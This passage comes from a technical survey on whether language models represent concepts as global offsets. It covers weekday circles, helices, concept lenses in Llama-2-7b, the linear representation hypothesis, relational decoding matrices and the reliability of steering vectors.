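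Suppose the offset is (1, 0) for *nurse* and *patient*, which are related by care, (0, 1) for *frog* and *tadpole*, which are related by parenthood, and (1, 1) for *mother* and *baby*, which are related by both. The offset for *mother* and *baby* has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two, so both of those analogies are good. The other two offsets have a cosine of 0 with each other, so the analogy between them is bad. An embedding can therefore represent both relations of a pair, but only if the offsets in a good analogy are not exactly parallel.

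### The week as a circle

Language models arrange some cyclic concepts in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into many simpler features. Replacing one day's angle on the circle with another's changed the model's answers to questions that involve counting forward through the week. They concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for such calculations. In more recent work cited in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues attribute Llama's reasoning about cyclic concepts to base-10 addition, so the model may represent the answer on the circle without using the circle to compute it.

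Suppose the seven days are vectors of length 1, evenly spaced around such a circle at 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The offset from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Tuesday gives (0.25, 1.56), which is 21.8 degrees from Wednesday and 29.6 degrees from Tuesday, so offset arithmetic correctly returns Wednesday, the closest day by angle. The table shows the results of adding the same offset to the other days.

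| Starting day | Right answer | Angle between the right offset and the one added | Answer without input exclusion | Answer with input exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Wednesday | 51.4° | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 102.9° | Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Friday | 154.3° | Thursday | Wednesday |
| Friday | Saturday | 154.3° | Thursday | Thursday |
| Saturday | Sunday | 102.9° | Friday | Friday |
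| Sunday | Monday | 51.4° | Monday | Wednesday or Saturday (tie) |

Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday offset to Wednesday moves the point only 6 degrees around the circle, so the nearest day is still Wednesday. When the input days are excluded, the nearest day is Thursday, which is the right answer, even though the offset is more than 90 degrees away from the one that leads from Wednesday to Thursday. Added to Thursday, Friday or Saturday, the same offset moves the point backward, and for Friday and Saturday the nearest day is the previous one. Added to Sunday, it gives a point exactly in Monday's direction, but the standard rule excludes Monday because it appears in the question.

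If two steps have offsets of equal length, using one in place of the other gives a point closer to the correct day than to the starting day only when the offsets are less than 60 degrees apart. Only neighboring steps meet this condition. Days in a real embedding also share many other properties, but if these add the same vector to every day, at right angles to the circle, the ranking of the days does not change.

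Rotating by 51.4 degrees gives the right answer for every day, so the relation is regular. Yet its offset concentration score is −0.17, lower than for random directions. The score is negative because the seven offsets add up to zero. For any cycle of n equally long steps, the average cosine between different offsets is −1/(n − 1). A low score can therefore mean that a relation has no rule, or that its rule is something other than a fixed step, such as a rotation.

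In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) sum up earlier research by describing concept spaces as "locally linear yet globally curved". How many steps a single offset stays accurate for depends on how closely the values are spaced. On the weekday circle, the offset between one pair of consecutive days is a poor approximation even for the next pair. On a circle with 365 days, the offset would turn by only about one degree per day, so the offset from January 1 to January 2 would still be roughly right at the end of January.

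### Reading a value and moving it

A relation doesn't have to be a cycle for the fixed step to fail. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives the example of a helix, a curve shaped like a coil spring:

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t).

A linear readout can recover t exactly, since t is the first coordinate, but moving a point along the curve is harder. At t = 0 the point is (0, 1, 0) and the curve runs in the direction (1, 0, 1). If we follow that direction until t has risen by 0.1, we reach (0.1, 1, 0.1), which is about 0.005 away from the curve's point for that value. If t rises by 1, the distance is 0.49.

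The starting point matters as much as the length of the step. Half a turn later, at t = π, the curve runs in the direction (1, 0, −1). Adding the step (0.1, 0, 0.1) there misses the right point by 0.20, more than the length of the step. The first coordinate still rises by exactly 0.1, so the edit would pass a test with a linear probe even though the point is no longer on the curve.

The general reason is short. Suppose a readout w recovers t, so that w · φ(t) = t. Then

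φ(t) = t w/‖w‖² + n(t),

where n(t) is at right angles to w and can be anything at all. For one vector to move every point correctly, n(t) must either stay fixed or change at a constant rate as t rises, which makes the curve a straight line. If one vector can move a concept everywhere, a linear readout for it must exist, but the converse is false. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a global offset. Whether the error in n(t) changes the model's behavior depends on what its later layers do with that part of the vector.

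On a long helix, the best single vector for raising t by a small amount points along the axis. Its cosine with each true offset is about 0.71, because each offset moves equally far along the axis and around it. The average cosine between two offsets is about 0.5. So when offsets only partly share a direction, the cause can be a curve or random differences between pairs.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found similar shapes in MolmoBot, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers rotated the robot's wrist through its full range, from −172.8 to 172.8 degrees, and recorded internal states in the part of the model that produces the actions. The states formed an open arc whose ends were far apart, although the wrist positions they represent differ by only 14 degrees. Because the arc is not a cycle, a fixed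 step is algebraically possible. But the arc bends, so the direction that represents further rotation depends on the current angle.

To edit the angle, the researchers trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle, where turning by a given angle is the same operation everywhere. The robot then turned its wrist the wrong way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. According to the researchers, the edited states represent the wrist's current angle rather than a command, so the model corrected for a rotation that had not happened. A suitable geometry therefore does not guarantee that an edit will change behavior as intended.

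Distance to the target object behaved more like a regional offset, with different directions for different parts of its range. Linear probes for distances below 15 cm and for distances between 15 and 70 cm used almost perpendicular directions (cosine 0.04). Removing 32 directions for the far range destroyed the far readings but left the near ones largely intact. On artificial data that encoded distance along a single direction, the same kind of probes had a cosine of at least 0.92, so the probing method did not create the split. The researchers suggest that one direction may not be precise enough for both approaching an object and grasping it.

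### Straight paths and curved paths

If a concept follows a curve, editing a model's internal states along that curve should produce more natural behavior than editing them along a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the internal states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's state with each of 50 points along the straight line between the two averages, or each of 50 points along the curve, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

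Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors. On the idealized weekday circle, that line passes within about 0.22 radii of the center, where no day is much closer than the others.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal answer probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it along each path. The table also gives the correlation between the distance between two answers in the internal states and their distance along this second curve.

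| Concept | Departure from normal outputs, straight path | Departure, curved path | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Straight paths also did badly for letters and ages, which formed open curves, so the failure does not require a cycle. These concepts have many intermediate values, so we can also distinguish a gradual curve from separate regions with an abrupt edge. The outputs changed smoothly along the fitted curve, which favors a gradual curve.

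Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for internal states that would produce it. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, though the match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. They saw a similar effect in a small model trained to predict video of a car on a hill. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place.

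The experiments do not test whether one vector works for every pair. Each straight path used the offset between its own two endpoints, so it reached the right answer but went wrong in between. Someone who only wants to change Monday into Thursday can use the straight step, as long as it comes from that pair.

The measure also counts a mixture of Monday and Thursday as unnatural because questions about adding days never involve one, although other sentences do. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) compares the fitted ring with Llama's internal states on 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The prompts cover every pair of days at five levels of confidence. If the states for uncertainty between distant days lie inside the ring, a straight path across it passes through states that the model also reaches on its own. This would not affect the calculation for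 the seven days, which uses only the days themselves.

### Where a flat space is enough

Some concepts don't need a curve, such as the gripper command in MolmoBot, where a single direction was enough to switch between open and closed. The researchers searched for the change to each internal state that would reverse the command while leaving the arm still, and one direction accounted for about 70% of the variation among these changes. Moving along that direction also disturbed the arm, and preventing this took further directions. The gripper has only two values, though, which leaves little room for a curve.

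The gripper's position in the room looks like a better example of a global offset, because straight paths through the room stayed nearly straight in a three-dimensional subspace of the internal states. But the researchers found that subspace with a linear readout, and any accurate linear readout would make the paths look straight. The states could still bend in the dimensions the readout ignored.

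*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, testing ten ways of representing concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days. Several of them use an affine subspace, a flat space of one or more dimensions that need not pass through the origin. The researchers drew random points from each representation, moved a model's internal state toward them and had another model judge the resulting text. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines relevance to the concept, fluency, adherence to the original instruction and the variety of animals or days mentioned.

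In Gemma 3 1B, the five affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59 on average, while the two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Much of the advantage came from placing the flat space at the average of the concept's internal states. Points drawn around that average in random directions scored 1.39 in this model, though they did much worse in the other three models.

Appapogu and colleagues tried the curve-fitting method of Wurgaft and colleagues only on days of the week, because it needs values in a known order. These are the scores for three of the models:

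| Representation of days | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Curve fitted to all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve fitted with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Written instruction, no editing | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve clearly outperformed the flat space only in the largest model, and only when it used all seven days. The affine methods used only some of the days. With the same days left out, the curve tied with the best affine method in one model and did worse in the other two. Asking the model to mention days of the week worked better than the curve or the affine methods in two of the three models.

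This is good evidence that steering a model toward a concept often does not require following a curve, even when the concept's values lie on one. But the benchmark measures whether the text mentions days and how varied they are, not whether an edit turns Monday into Tuesday and Thursday into Friday. The whole weekday circle lies in a plane, so random points in that plane can yield every day of the week, even though no single vector in it leads from each day to the next.

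## Does offset arithmetic survive inside large language models?

Word2vec gives each word one embedding, so the offset from *Greece* to *Athens* is the same in every sentence. A large language model also starts with a fixed embedding for each token, but every layer then adds a vector that depends partly on the preceding text. The running total after a layer is the token's hidden state. The hidden state for *bank* therefore changes from layer to layer and also differs between a sentence about rivers and one about money. Llama-2-7b, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

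Hidden states also contain more kinds of information than word2vec vectors, whose offsets reflect only differences in which words appear nearby. The model uses its hidden states to predict the next token, so they include a word's meaning, spelling and position, along with clues about what comes next. The offset between two hidden states mixes differences in all of these.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used a linear map to recover an athlete's sport from the hidden state of the athlete's name in GPT-J. This worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then accuracy fell sharply. When the sport came directly after the name in the prompt, as in "LeBron James basketball", accuracy kept improving in later layers. They suggest that the later layers may drop facts about the current word to make room for predicting the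 next token. This may also be why Mahajan and colleagues got such low analogy scores from the final layers of Llama 3 and Mistral.

### Concept heads and token heads

If spelling and other information interfere with analogies, removing them should help. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, using parts of the model that copy text.

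Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some, called induction heads, continue a sequence that has appeared before. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token exactly, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the word consists of several tokens.

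To find concept heads, they gave the model a string of random tokens followed by a name, then repeated the string. They took one head's output just before the name would repeat and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. If this made the name's second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole name. For token heads, they used random tokens in place of names and measured the effect on the next token.

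Disabling Llama-2-7b's top concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text. When its top token heads were disabled instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied word for word.

A head's weights include two matrices, V and O, whose product determines what the head extracts from a hidden state and passes on. For the later analogy tests, Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up these products for the 80 highest-scoring concept heads:

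L = Σ OV.

Multiplying a hidden state by L, the concept lens, keeps mainly the information that concept heads copy. The token lens is built the same way. The number 80 came from the earlier experiments on copying and translation, so it was not tuned to make analogies work.

### Analogies through a lens

The test has four steps:

1. Put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for places, and record the hidden state of its last token at one layer.
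2. Multiply the state by a lens, or leave it unchanged.
3. Compute a sum such as Athens − Greece + China.
4. Find the nearest word to the result among all the words in that relation's list.

The candidate list includes the input words, and Feucht and colleagues report that wrong answers were often one of them. Including these words makes the test fair and keeps its main difficulty, but the test is still easier than searching a whole vocabulary because the list is short. The currency list, for example, has 30 countries, so there are at most 60 candidates.

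On capital cities, raw hidden states gave the right answer 47% of the time, and the concept lens raised this to 80%. That is about as accurate as the model itself when it names capitals after seeing five examples. For pairs like *code* and *coding*, Feucht and colleagues give approximate figures of 30% for raw states and 80% with the token lens. The best lens depended on the relation:

| Relation | Example | What worked |
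|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Greece, Athens | concept lens |
| Family words | uncle, aunt | concept lens |
| Present participles | code, coding | token lens |
| Plural nouns | cow, cows | either lens |
| Verbs with -s | search, searches | token lens only |
| Adverbs, comparatives, superlatives | big, bigger | neither lens beat the sum of all heads |

The last row is a control that sums the OV products of every attention head in the model. It did worse than the concept lens on capitals and family words, so the gain there depends on which heads are combined. Comparatives and superlatives change both meaning and spelling, which may be why neither lens had an advantage on them.

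Offset arithmetic failed on opposites. Feucht and colleagues say this is because the relation runs in both directions, but their list puts the negative word second, as in *likely* and *unlikely*, so the failure needs another explanation.

Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the introductory phrase, probably because the model doesn't represent a word like *real* as a currency when it appears alone.

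### Global in a subspace, unreliable in the full space

A small calculation shows how a lens can reveal a regular offset. Suppose the change from a country to its capital adds the same vector r, of length 1, to every hidden state. Each pair also differs in spelling and other respects, by a vector of length s at right angles to r and to the corresponding vectors of other pairs. The cosine between two offsets is then

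1 / (1 + s²).

If s is 2, the cosine is 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, and a test that allows the input words as answers returns the starting word. After a projection that keeps only the meaning, the cosine is 1. In this example the offset is global within a subspace, although measurements in the full space would suggest that it hardly exists.

The results for Llama-2-7b are consistent with this. The two lenses use all 4,096 dimensions, but accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, a sixteenth of the total.

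This argument is risky because researchers who are free to choose a subspace can make almost any relation look regular. In one dimension, all offsets point either forward or backward. If a linear readout gives countries low values and capitals high ones, every offset from a country to a capital is parallel along that readout. A subspace is informative only if researchers chose it without looking at the relation and it still distinguishes the possible answers. The concept lens does well on both criteria, because its heads came from a copying task and a correct answer required *Beijing*, not just any capital. Researchers could still choose the best layer for each relation, but they could do the same for raw states.

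If "nearest" means the smallest straight-line distance, the 60-degree condition applies whatever the lengths of the hidden states. Equally long offsets must then be within 60 degrees of each other whenever the test's answer is correct, and 80% of the answers about capitals were correct.

These experiments used only Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. Liu and colleagues found little sign of useful parallelograms in four newer models, but they looked at the full hidden states, where other information may have obscured them. It is also unclear whether Llama-2-7b itself uses these offsets. In GPT-2 Medium, an older model, later layers produce a vector that turns *Poland* into *Warsaw* when added to the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues speculate that this is the same kind of vector as Athens − Greece in the concept subspace, but they did not test this.

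### Why the choice of geometry matters

A lens changes which differences between hidden states count as large. Training itself leaves this choice open, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had shown. The "linear representation hypothesis" is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Park and colleagues separated three versions of it:

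- the offsets of pairs such as *king* and *queen* share a direction
- a linear probe can measure the concept
- adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone

They studied the last step of a language model, where a vector λ represents the text so far and each possible next word has an output vector γ. The probability of a word is proportional to e^(λ·γ). Since each word has only one output vector, these vectors are more like word2vec embeddings than like hidden states in the middle of the model. The first version is defined to allow offsets of different lengths, so it is the weaker global claim, which is only about direction.

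Suppose we stretch one axis of all the output vectors by a factor of 3 and shrink the same axis of all the text vectors by 3. Every product λ · γ stays the same, and so does every prediction. But two output offsets at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Training depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer one cosine to the other.

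Exactly equal offsets remain equal after any such change, so the exact global claim does not depend on the geometry. However, every measure of how nearly the claim holds depends on it, including the OCS and all the nearest-neighbor tests.

Park and colleagues proposed a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles. With some further assumptions, this amounts to rescaling the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in all directions. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, 22 of them from BATS. For every concept except the relation between things and their parts, a pair's offset was closer to the average offset of the other pairs than the offsets of random word pairs were. Adding a gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from *king* to *queen*.

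The comparison with random pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffled pairs of countries and capitals would probably also have passed. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* raises a related objection, that the right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular.

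The original method also requires pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no such pair expresses truthfulness, and that one pair can express several concepts at once. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

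The word "linear" now covers even more claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work assumes the hypothesis to justify tools such as linear probes.

The best direction for reading a concept from a hidden state can be a poor offset for changing it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the probe that reads it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a hidden state and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe along (1, −1) reads "cat" without interference from "happy" because it is at right angles to the "happy" vector. But adding (1, −1) to the state would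 add "cat" twice and remove "happy" once.

### When a relation needs a matrix

A lens keeps the fixed step and changes the space. Hernandez and colleagues instead let the step vary with the subject. They approximated the model's route from a subject's hidden state s in a middle layer to the final-layer state o, which determines the answer, as

o ≈ Ws + b.

If the matrix W leaves every subject s unchanged, all subjects receive the same step b, as in offset arithmetic. Otherwise the step is Ws − s + b, which depends on s. Unlike a fixed step, a matrix can handle many-to-one relations, for example by mapping every trumpeter to *trumpet*.

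Hernandez and colleagues estimated W by calculating how the model's output responds to small changes in s for eight example subjects and averaging the results, not by training it on answers. This is a tangent approximation, so its accuracy on new subjects shows how far the model's computation stays nearly linear.

They tested 47 relations, counting only facts that the model already got right. For 48% of the relations, the approximation gave the model's own answer for most subjects. It did better than a plain offset in all four types of relation: facts, common sense, language and social bias. But when the relation was between companies and their CEOs, no method gave the model's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

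The poor result for the plain offset is weaker evidence about word analogies than it seems, because the offset in this experiment runs from a middle layer to the last one and so also has to account for everything the layers in between do. The test on Llama-2-7b compared *Greece* and *Athens* at the same layer, where a fixed offset is more likely to work.

Later results support the use of a matrix. Xia (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, reached 90% agreement with the model on relations between word forms, and multiplying by a matrix alone worked nearly as well as also adding an offset. So a relation can be very regular in a language model even when the offset contributes little.

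The method may also have caused some of the failures in 2023. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on more examples to predict the answer's output vector from the subject's hidden state. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer among roughly 100,000 tokens was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These relations are therefore at least partly linear in the sense that a matrix can read out the answer, which does not mean that a single offset leads to it.

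### One steering vector for every input

Steering vectors are a practical use of offset arithmetic. Researchers average the difference between hidden states with and without some behavior, then add the resulting vector to the model's hidden states, using the same vector for every input. If the behavior has a global offset, the vector should work on nearly every input.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on the chat version of Llama-2-7b with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and attitudes. For each set, they computed a vector at layer 13 from 250 questions and tried it on 500 others. They measured whether the vector raised the desired answer's score relative to the other answer's.

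The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they moved the model in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% in the best question set to 50% in the worst. These failures occurred on new questions from the same set, without the change of domain that caused many truth probes to fail.

The average offset is well defined even when many individual questions do not follow it, so too little data does not explain the mismatch. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from smaller samples with one from 500 examples. With 150 examples, the cosine similarity was already above 0.95 for most sets.

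However, the average depends on the prompts. Braun and colleagues wrote the training prompts in seven ways, some with instructions or worked examples, and obtained vectors whose cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of this spread arose because they recorded the hidden state at the answer for some versions and just before it for others. All seven still had similar success, so a behavior may have several directions that work about equally well.

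Two properties of the training data predicted which sets would work:

- **Agreement:** the cosine between each question's offset and the average offset, which is closely related to the OCS. In the six worst sets, the offsets were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the average.
- **Separation:** the distance between the two groups of hidden states along the steering vector, relative to their spread. In the worst sets, the groups overlapped.

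We would expect this pattern if steering works to the extent that a shared offset exists. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviors, but random differences between questions could also have scattered the offsets.

Steering can also fail when the offset is regular. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether a model's output step can already use the hidden state at an earlier layer. This test, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to that state and checks whether the right answer ranks first. Across 24 two-way concepts in five models, the test's accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

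For continents, peak accuracy was about 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama-8B. For concepts based on odd and even numbers, accuracy was below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

The results varied greatly by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could predict the next item in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, while the logit lens could not decode it before layer 18. Steering these sequences had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 24.

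Billa describes the information in the earlier layers as nonlinear, but the logit lens checks only one linear map, and another linear map might have found that information. A direction for refusing requests did work at the middle layer of a small Llama model. The prediction also depends on comparing similar tasks. Across five more varied tasks, the correlation was 0.18, which is not statistically significant.

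A steering vector can therefore fail because the offset differs between inputs, or because later layers do not turn a shared offset into the intended answer. Only the first problem is evidence against a global offset. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure how consistent the offsets are across inputs and also apply the logit lens, using the same concepts and the layer where they add the vector.
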